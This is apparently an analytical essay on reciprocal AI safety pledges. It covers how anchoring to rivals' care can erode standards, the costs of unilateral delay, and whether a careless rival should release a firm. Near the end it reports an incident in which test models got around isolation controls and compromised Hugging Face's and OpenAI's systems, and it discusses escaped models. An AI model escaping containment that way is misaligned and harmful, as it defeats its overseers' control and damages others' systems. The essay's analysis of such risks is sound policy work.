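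After one round, all the firms are at 9.5. That is now the lowest, middle and highest level in the industry, so those three anchors give the same reference for the next round, and the firms fall to about 9.03. Whichever of the three they use, the firms keep slipping together, reaching 7.74 after five rounds and 5.99 after ten.

In the tenth round, each firm is still only 5 percent below its reference and could defend its latest step as trivial. But the industry's level of care has fallen by 40 percent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many small increases in risk accumulate without anyone noticing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* connects it to how companies measure marginal risk. If the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can seem to add little risk while the total becomes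 unacceptable.

How far the firms fall depends heavily on the rate. With a shortfall of 1 percent per round, they would still be above 9 after ten rounds, while with 10 percent they would be at about 3.5. Nobody knows the rate for AI companies, or how long a round would be. A round might be the time between two versions of a framework, which for Anthropic has recently been a month or two.

The best evidence that imperfect matching can wear down cooperation comes from the laboratory. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every student had 20 tokens, which were worth money, and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor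 lost 0.6. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round, with declines in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter also asked each student how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Only 23 percent were free riders who would never give anything. Fifty-five percent would give more if others gave more, but many of them wanted to give somewhat less than the others did.

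To test whether this explained the decline, the researchers simulated the game with different kinds of players. When every simulated player exactly matched what the others had given in the previous round, contributions stayed at 8. When the players followed the students' actual preferences, contributions fell. They also fell when all the players were identical and followed the students' average preference, which was to give about 1 token plus 0.43 for each token the others gave. Free riders sped up the decline but weren't necessary for it.

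Players with this average preference give about 1 token even when nobody else gives anything, so their contributions level off at about 1.7 tokens instead of falling to zero.

The experiment supports the mechanism of the erosion example but not its numbers. The students fell short of one another by much more than 5 percent, and they were responding to an average, whereas other experiments have tested a median rule directly. The reason for the decline in contributions is also disputed. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* argues that contributions decline mainly because people learn what pays. If so, the students' behavior is weaker evidence about firms that sincerely try to match each other and fall slightly short.

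AI companies' own documents show some signs of gradual slippage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared successive versions of two frameworks from 2025. In February xAI (now SpaceXAI) committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous capability by comparison with the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, but changed the comparison to "historical rates". According to the study, some changes may reflect learning, and a company's practice can differ from its documents. The study also doesn't show that either company was copying a rival, which ratcheting down would require.

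The erosion calculation assumes that every firm falls short of its reference. If some firms match theirs exactly, the anchors differ again. When firms count themselves, a rule that anchors to the *k*-th highest level needs *k* exact firms to stop the slide. The highest-level rule needs only one, and that firm stays at 10 while the others stay at 9.5, however many rounds pass. The median rule needs three exact firms, and the lowest-level rule needs all five. So a higher anchor helps against erosion, as long as at least one firm matches its reference exactly.

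### Floors and rules against backsliding

An absolute floor stops the slide even if no firm is careful about matching. With a floor of 7, the five firms fall to 7.35 over the first six rounds, as before. In the seventh round they would have fallen to 6.98, but the floor keeps them at 7 from then on.

This assumes that firms keep to the floor exactly. If they fall 5 percent short of it too, they end up at 6.65 and stay there, because the floor doesn't move when they miss it. A shortfall compounds only when it lowers the next year's reference.

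Another solution is to forbid each firm from going below its own past level. This would keep everyone at 10 from the start in the erosion example, and it would stop the leader from slipping to 8 in the earlier one. Williams and colleagues mention a related principle in European transport regulation, which says that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art.

The drafter needs to specify that firms compare themselves with the best level they have ever reached, so that landing 5 percent short each time leaves them at 9.5. If they compare themselves with last year instead, the same shortfall takes them down to 6 again.

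The main drawback of this rule is that it can lock in outdated measures. Suppose Harrow, the haulage firm, required drivers to record their rest in paper logbooks, then installed devices that record it automatically. A rule against reducing overall care would let Harrow drop the logbooks. But overall care is hard to assess, so a practical rule would probably list specific measures, including the logbooks. An AI company could similarly have to maintain a filter that a better one had made redundant. The rule may also discourage experiments, because a firm that tries a costly safeguard might never be allowed to drop it.

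A company can combine a floor with any of the anchors by promising to keep whichever is higher:

**care = max(floor, anchor)**

With a median anchor and a floor of 5, a firm owes 6 when the median is 6, and 9 when the median rises to 9. If three rivals drop to 0 and pull the median down to 0, the firm owes 5. The floor changes what the firm owes only when the median falls below 5, so it adds nothing to the firm's burden while its rivals are careful.

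One firm's floor can also keep other firms from lowering their safety levels too far, depending on their anchor. If one firm never goes below 5 and the other four match the industry's highest level, none of them has to fall below 5. If they match the median, three of the five firms need floors of 5 to get the same result. If they match the lowest level, all five need one, because each floor limits only the firm that has it.

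### One number, full compliance and perfect observation

The example leaves out a great deal, and some of the omissions change the results.

The first is that it describes a firm's care with one number. If one firm scores 10 for security and 2 for testing, and another scores 2 for security and 10 for testing, both average 6. Nothing changes if they match each other's averages. But if each matches the best score on every measure, both averages rise to 10, and if each matches the worst, both fall to 2.

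The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* show how large this effect could be. The best framework scored 34 percent overall, but a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Amazon, for example, scored only 18 percent overall but had the highest score, 74 percent, for containment measures, which protect models from theft. A promise to match "the most careful company" could therefore mean scoring 34 or 54 percent. A promise to match the least careful company is ambiguous too, because the lowest overall score was 8 percent, while a company that copied the worst practice on every criterion would score 8 percent or less.

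Full compliance is also an optimistic assumption, and the effect of a median rule depends on which firms comply. If only the firms at 10, 8 and 6 in the original line-up adopt the rule, and they do no more than it requires, they all settle at 6 while the others stay at 4 and 2. The industry's average then falls from 6 to 4.8. If only the firms at 4 and 2 adopt it, the average rises to 7.2. Since careful firms are probably more willing to sign safety pledges, a median rule could reduce care overall unless it is only a minimum and the careful firms choose to exceed it.

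Whether firms would want to comply depends on what they stand to gain. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh describe, for instance, the firm that is behind always races, and the leader pauses only until safety or its rival catches up.

Finally, real firms can't observe one another perfectly, and their mistakes affect each anchor differently. Suppose all five firms are at 6, but in every round each firm sees one rival as one point lower than it is and another as one point higher. Each firm then sees levels of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, including its own. Under the lowest-level rule, they all drop to 5 in the first round and reach 0 after six. Under the highest-level rule, they climb to 10 in four rounds. Under the median rule, they stay at 6. The mistakes cancel out on average, but the lowest-level rule follows only the underestimates and the highest-level rule only the overestimates.

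The mistakes may not cancel out. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why companies might underestimate their rivals' safeguards, including that some safeguards are confidential. If every firm saw its rivals as 5 percent less careful than they were, the slide from 10 to 6 would happen under a lowest-level or median rule, even with every firm exactly matching what it saw.

Firms may also act on what they expect rivals to do, before rivals do it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take their competitors' expected systems into account, each could behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. In the example, five firms at 6 under the lowest-level rule might each expect one of the others to drop to 0. All five would then drop to 0, confirming what each had expected.

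## What does holding back cost a firm, and when is it worth it?

The five firms in the last section followed their rules no matter how much they lost. Real firms will weigh what they lose against what they gain. Safety measures use computing power and staff time, and they can also make a firm fall behind its rivals. Whether it falls behind depends on how much time its rivals lose, because if every firm loses a month, they all keep their positions.

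### When slowing down pays for itself

Fudenberg and Koh model how a firm that holds back can fall behind its rival. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), which sets how fast its capabilities grow. Safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, *g*, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that limit, both firms face a risk of disaster, which tends to grow the further it goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

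In the model, development is free. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises. Holding back therefore costs a firm the profit growth it forgoes.

Suppose that full speed adds one unit of capability a year, that safety advances half as fast (*g* = 0.5), and that α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both slow down to the speed of safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow half as fast, at 0.1. Racing together therefore earns each firm an extra 0.1 a year, and this is worth having unless the risk of disaster takes away at least as much. Starting from the safety boundary, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

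**effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)**

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The effective hazard is the constant rate of risk that would make racing as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk. A rate of 0.1 means a little under one chance in ten of disaster in each year of racing.

The same number also determines whether selfish firms can keep up their restraint. When it is below 0.1, permanent pacing is never an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm could gain by changing its own behavior. Either firm could race forever and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival did.

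Between 0.1 and 0.25, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to respond in kind, and races if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 0.25, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't.

The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, the growth that a leading firm gives up if it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. It is higher than 0.1 because the rival's progress keeps reducing the leader's profit. In this example, a firm gives up two and a half times as much growth by holding back alone as it would if its rival also held back. Reciprocal pledges could be most useful between the two boundaries, where holding back is worthwhile only if both firms do it.

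Fudenberg and Koh work through a case from this middle region, with different numbers. A firm on the safety boundary has a small lead and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing anyway, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its starting profit, while racing from the outset is worth 0.3448. Racing is worth only 1.5 percent more, but a profit-maximizing firm would still choose it. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, slowing down becomes worthwhile, even though the leader loses its whole lead.

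Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the risk beyond the boundary was constant, the two cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.04 and 0.1. Anything that speeds up safety research therefore reduces what a firm gives up by holding back. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader races on, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing a lot of growth while still being exposed to the danger. A firm that wants to hold back should therefore do so early.

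All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In another version of the model, new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm can then break the truce, race unseen for that long, and keep the lead it built even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

Pacing can survive longer periods of secrecy when the risk is higher. The same example assumes constant risk beyond the boundary and firms that discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If the risk is 0.15 a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can last only if capabilities stay hidden for no more than about 1.8 years. If the risk is 0.11, the limit is about four months. Above 0.25, secrecy no longer affects whether pacing can last. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the case for restraint is marginal, and outside evaluators with access to internal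 models could reduce that secrecy.

These firms care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, restraint would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

### A month lost alone and a month lost together

Gan's model of three laboratories gives a larger penalty for acting alone. Apart from any gain in safety, a month's delay lowers a laboratory's expected payoff by about 0.25 percent if all three delay together, because they wait longer for the same rewards. If one delays alone, its expected payoff falls by about 2.75 percent, because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. At that rate, a six-week delay would lower it by nearly 4 percent. The White House accord leaves this penalty in place because it doesn't limit speed.

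The ratio of eleven depends heavily on how much a head start matters. Gan had no direct evidence about that, and chose a value that would make racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. If a head start mattered half as much, the cost of delaying alone would fall to 1.5 percent a month, six times the cost of a shared delay. The exact ratio is doubtful, but in both models delaying alone costs considerably more than delaying together.

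Slowing research also delays a laboratory less than one might expect. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power, finishes the dangerous stretch of development in 22.1 months instead of 18, because growth in its total computing power makes up for much of the cut.

When one firm holds back in Gan's model, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win, and some may speed up in response. A rival that already has a good chance of winning a very large prize slows down because it now has more to lose from a catastrophe, while a rival with a small chance speeds up because the prize is now within reach.

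When one laboratory makes a small cut, its rivals slow down too if the ratio of the prize to what each laboratory is worth without it is more than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of laboratories. If the ratio is less, they speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three laboratories and 15 with five. Rivals are therefore less likely to follow a firm's restraint in a crowded industry, at least when firms choose one pace and keep to it, as they do in Gan's model.

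Gan's main scenario has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small cut by one leaves the others' speed unchanged. Larger cuts slow them a little. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement that the same cut by all three would bring.

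Gan doesn't report how much the laboratory that stops would lose, but the paper's formulas imply that the laboratory's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff by only about a fifth. The payoff would fall less because the industry's chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 25 to 43 percent, and the laboratory is worth something even without the prize.

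A more moderate cut, to 10 percent of computing power, would put the laboratory about ten months behind its rivals and reduce its chance of the prize to about 19 percent. Its expected payoff would hardly change, because the extra safety would roughly make up for the lower chance of winning. This is encouraging for careful firms, but it depends on Gan's very high starting risk. If catastrophe were unlikely anyway, the laboratory would reduce its chance of the prize for a much smaller gain in safety.

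### What people do when a rival cuts corners

Both models assume that firms calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examined how people behave in a simpler race. The experiment recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

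At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. This was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on their group.

A race lasted nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 units each in the group where the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

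People in that group still chose unsafe development frequently, about as often as people in the 60 percent group. The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, that greater danger would make people more careful and that people with more appetite for risk would behave differently.

They then looked for other explanations in 2,888 choices by 338 of the players, in 172 pairs. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Players appeared to copy their rivals' unsafe choices, though none had made a pledge with a clause that allowed them to.

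This evidence is only suggestive. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others. When a different analysis allowed for that, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could explain the difference. But that analysis may be too strict, because two players who kept copying each other would also look like a reckless pair.

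The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had just chosen safe development. This result was barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again.

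The setting also differs from AI development because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a real firm bears only part of the danger it creates. A firm might therefore have less reason to be careful than these players did.

### What pauses and monitoring have cost so far

The burden is clearest for OpenAI's monitoring of its own models, which adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. Work that would take five computers without monitoring takes six. According to Constantin, OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Since August 7 it has also monitored all of Astra's work with tools. The 20 percent figure is OpenAI's own estimate, but an auditor with access to the company's systems could check it.

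OpenAI has also lost time. In August 2026 it paused, for about two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it put its largest training run on hold. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It published the system card for GPT-6.2 less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, so the interruptions didn't keep it out of the market for long. OpenAI hasn't said how much revenue they cost.

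Some of the lost weeks resulted from earlier carelessness rather than caution. The August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. If monitoring at 20 percent could have prevented that lost time, it might have been the smaller burden.

Anthropic has delayed launches and diverted staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. On November 30, it announced that it was moving more than 100 further employees to safety and security, including some of its most senior model builders. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which pushed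 back some launches.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next generation of models by six weeks. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had been planned for November and will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, the delay equals half of it.

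It is less certain that customers will have to wait six weeks longer. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the delay as a postponed release, but other reports describe a later start to training. A company that starts training late might make up some of the lost time or lose more.

Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. The week before, the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83.

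The rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its share price was already moving a lot. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which may have persuaded some investors that its technology was more valuable than they had thought. Amodei also asked Congress that day for rules that would slow down Anthropic's competitors, and investors may have liked the prospect of a shared delay. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

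### What companies say they have given up

Companies also describe their sacrifices in ways that outsiders can't check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The preceding essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), says the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". Neither statement includes a figure for lost sales. Amodei was more specific at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was.

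These claims may well be true. But a company benefits from a reputation for sacrifice, and nobody can observe what it would have earned by going ahead. Anthropic could have lost an early lead by delaying six months, or lost very little if the product wasn't ready to sell.

Caution can also bring in money and talent, which neither model includes. Amodei says many recruits have joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that competitors became much more interested in those practices once a few candidates told them this was their reason. If that is right, a company loses less overall from a visible safety measure than the computing power or delay alone would suggest. The benefit probably shrinks as rivals adopt the same measure, because the company no longer stands out.

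Anthropic's waiting period gives a better idea of how the company sees its costs. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. For a law that would also bind its competitors, Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is thus willing to support a shared wait four to six times as long as the one it will accept alone. The comparison is rough, because the legal wait would apply only to significantly more powerful models and Anthropic calls its own version an experiment. Still, the pattern fits what the theoretical models would predict if a firm loses more by delaying alone than by delaying alongside its competitors.

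Critics consider these sacrifices very small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule adds 51 months to the most dangerous stretch of development, and six weeks is less than 3 percent of that. The sacrifices companies have made so far are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a pledge required a delay of a year or more.

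### Which anchor costs the most?

How much a pledge costs a firm depends on how much care it demands and whether rivals are taking similar care at the time. The five firms at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 illustrate both. Suppose the firms at 10 and 2 are each considering a pledge. Each pledge would count only the firm's rivals and treat the anchor as a minimum, and the absolute floor would be 5.

| Anchor | What the careful firm (10) owes today | What it owes if the rivals at 6, 4 and 2 drop to 0 | What it owes if all four rivals drop to 0 | How far the careless firm (2) must climb today |
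|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rival | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 points |
| Median | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 points |
| Absolute floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 points |
| Most careful rival | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 points |

For the careful firm, the likely order from least to most burdensome is the lowest-rival anchor, the median, the floor and the leader anchor. None of them burdens it today, because it already does more than they require. But it gives up the freedom to cut back later, which it will want most when its rivals have cut back and it alone is paying for care. By then, the lowest-rival and median anchors require almost nothing, while the floor still requires 5.

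Matching the most careful rival is probably the most expensive commitment, because a single careful rival is enough to keep the required level of care high. The firm also can't know in advance how much care it might have to take, whereas a fixed floor tells it from the start. The floor costs more only if every rival becomes careless, and each unit of care is then most expensive because no rival bears the same cost.

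For the careless firm, the anchors rank from least to most costly as the lowest rival, the floor, the median and the leader. The floor and the median swap places because this firm has to raise its level of care immediately, and a floor of 5 requires a smaller rise than its rivals' median of 7. The lowest-rival anchor may cost it nothing in practice, since such pledges usually let a firm do less without requiring it to do more.

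The careless firm would mostly have to take precautions that its rivals already take. It would lose an advantage over them, but the pledge wouldn't make it fall behind. But if it is already behind in capability, that advantage may be its main hope of catching up, and it has little reason to sign anything stronger than a pledge anchored to the least careful rival.

Both rankings depend on how high the floor is set. A floor of 9 would cost the careful firm more than any of the other anchors, and a floor of 1 would cost neither firm anything at present.

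The wording of a pledge can also matter more than its anchor. A pledge to match the industry median that made a firm stop work until it caught up could easily cost it more than Anthropic's duty to copy a better safeguard. That duty is anchored to the most careful rival but doesn't require a delay.

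## Should one careless rival release a firm from its pledge?

A firm gives up very little by anchoring its pledge to the least careful rival, and defenders of this approach argue that the public may not lose much either.

Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone break into a bank's computers, while another firm's equally capable model refuses. Criminals can simply use the rival's model, so the other firm's refusals prevent few crimes but still hinder honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If attackers already had an unrestricted model of the same ability, restrictions like these could leave defenders worse off than attackers.

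The careful firm may also lose customers to the careless one, which would leave it with less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. On this view, the firm gives up that influence for safeguards that no longer protect anyone.

Biologists sometimes reason similarly. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and AI companies mostly aren't.

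### Adding up the risks

Whether the argument works depends on how the two firms' risks combine. Suppose a careless rival has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The firm has a 1 percent chance if it is careful and 5 percent if it is careless.

If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of each firm's chance of avoiding it. With a careful firm this is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the total risk is 5.95 percent. With a careless firm it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the total risk is 9.75 percent. The firm's care is therefore worth 3.8 percentage points, compared with 4 if the rival didn't exist. The general formula is

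**value of care = (1 − rival's risk) × (careless risk − careful risk)**

The rival's risk would have to reach 50 percent before the firm's care lost half its value. The argument for release is stronger when the other developers are almost certain to cause a disaster anyway, because one firm's care then makes little difference. A commenter on the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is 99.2 percent, and it would still be 96 percent if one of them shut down completely.

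If the danger instead comes from an attacker who uses the least guarded model available, the total risk is 5 percent however careful the firm is. There are also cases in between, where only some of the people who could do harm with the firm's model would otherwise have done it with the rival's.

| Share of the firm's risk that the rival's model already creates | Total risk if the firm is careful | Total risk if the firm is careless | Value of the firm's care |
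|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent risks) | 5.95% | 9.75% | 3.8 points |
| Half | 5.5% | 7.4% | 1.9 points |
| Nine tenths | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.4 points |
| All (same attackers, same harm) | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Even 0.4 percentage points may be worth having. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, a difference of 0.4 points in its probability amounts to 40 expected deaths.

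A rival's carelessness can also make the firm's own care more valuable. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either one alone. If two careless firms together created a 12 percent risk instead of 9.75 percent, the firm's care would lower the risk by about 6 percentage points, more than it would without the rival.

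We can also use these numbers to test the claim about influence. If the risks are independent, a firm that relaxes from 1 to 5 percent leaves the combined risk unchanged only if its extra influence brings the rival down from 5 percent to 1, which means persuading the rival to adopt the standard the firm has just abandoned.

If attackers use the least guarded model, a firm does no harm at first by relaxing its safeguards. But if the rival then reforms, the attackers can move to the firm that relaxed, and the total risk stays at 5 percent until that firm restores its safeguards. So even in its strongest case, the argument justifies only a temporary reduction in safeguards.

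### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

Help with biological weapons probably falls in the middle of the table. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run, on troubleshooting and practical know-how relevant to biological risks. In August 2025 it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. A determined group refused by one company could therefore turn to other models, at least for the kind of help this test measured.

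But attackers don't always switch. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A would-be poisoner might use the best-known chatbot without knowing that a more helpful model exists, or might not be able to set up a downloaded one.

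This matters especially for weapons because OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is about novices, who are probably also the least likely to find and run the most dangerous model. A firm that drops its safeguards because experts can use a rival's model could help the people those safeguards were meant to stop.

The argument is stronger for hacking. Skilled attackers tend to know which tools are good, and many can run a model themselves. OpenAI has also said that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, because it expects competitors to adapt and techniques to spread.

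Even so, timing matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. A firm that restricts its strongest model for another six months gives defenders that much longer to fix weaknesses. Once an equally capable unguarded model is widely available, most of that benefit disappears, and restrictions on defenders become harder to justify. A somewhat weaker unguarded model doesn't have the same effect, since it may miss flaws that the stronger one would find.

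Loss of control inside a laboratory is close to the independent case. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards to see how well they could hack. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The damage would have been just as bad if another company had been even more careless. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behavior worse.

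Ordinary accidents also add up. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a rival's bad chatbot doesn't protect those users.

A company gains little by protecting a model from theft if thieves can already download an equivalent one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security in roughly this situation. The European Union's code of practice also seems to let a company compare its model with open ones when setting its security, although Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the company may do the same for its other safety measures.

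One careless rival can therefore be a good reason for a firm to relax a particular restriction on users, but it is a very poor reason to relax the containment of the firm's own models. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards "in that capability area", which for cybersecurity include protections against both malicious users and a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions). Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI weaken containment because a rival lacks misuse filters. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase ought to prevent this, but OpenAI could easily rule it out explicitly.

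### Which rivals should count?

The more developers a pledge counts as rivals, the more likely it is that at least one is careless. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of being careless in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is careless is then 27 percent with three rivals, 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty. If one careless rival is enough to release the firm, a pledge that counts every developer in the world would almost always release it.

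Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a very narrow exception. As Williams and colleagues recount, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only if AI could help in the defense and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024 Anthropic had widened the exception so that any frontier developer, even an ordinary competitor, could trigger it by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

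Other companies use different baselines. Microsoft compares its models with the tools currently available, including open-weight models, while Amazon looks at publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the lack of a shared baseline across organizations as a difficulty. The same release could make one company's model seem harmless without changing another company's obligations.

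For misuse, a sensible test is whether the people a firm is worried about can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A developer's size doesn't matter much, so even a company of twenty people should count if it has put a capable bioweapons assistant online. A weak model shouldn't count, even if a large company built it. Nor should the unreleased systems that OpenAI's clause covers, because attackers can't use one unless they steal it or work for its developer.

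A developer well behind the leaders should affect a firm's pledge only on abilities its own models have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that put open-weight models consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. In October 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that the gap was still narrow and that closed models weren't visibly pulling away. If the lag is 6 to 12 months, a firm would have to keep full safeguards on each new dangerous ability for about that long, and could then reconsider any that had become pointless.

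OpenAI's wording is looser here too. A rival's system counts once it has High or Critical capability, and the clause doesn't require it to be as capable as OpenAI's own. OpenAI could therefore cite a rival's model that had barely become useful to novices as a reason to relax the safeguards on a model of its own that was far better at the same task. Again, only the condition on overall risk could prevent this.

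Open-weight releases are the strongest grounds for freeing a firm from its pledge, because developers can't recall them and users can strip out their protections. They are also easier to examine than a rival's closed system, since anyone can test them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also says that most current evaluations fail to compare models systematically with what already exists. A firm should have to make that comparison for the specific harm in question before it relies on an open model.

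A narrow reference group also helps separate danger from ordinary competition. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, a Chinese one. A firm losing customers at those prices has a commercial problem, but the price difference doesn't show whether its safeguards have stopped working.

Under a narrow definition, a careless release lets a firm relax only the restrictions that the release has made useless. The firm's other restrictions stay in place, including the safeguards on its newer models. This prevents most of the damage that a lowest-rival anchor can do, but it also removes most of what makes the anchor easy for the firm to keep to.

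### How much do OpenAI's conditions protect?

OpenAI only has to stay "more protective" than the rival it cites. In the numerical example, where the rival's risk is 5 percent, OpenAI could therefore let its own risk rise from 1 percent to 4.9 percent. If the risks are independent, the two firms' combined risk would rise from 5.95 percent to about 9.66 percent. OpenAI would have kept its promise but given up more than 97 percent of the risk reduction it had achieved by being more careful than its rival.

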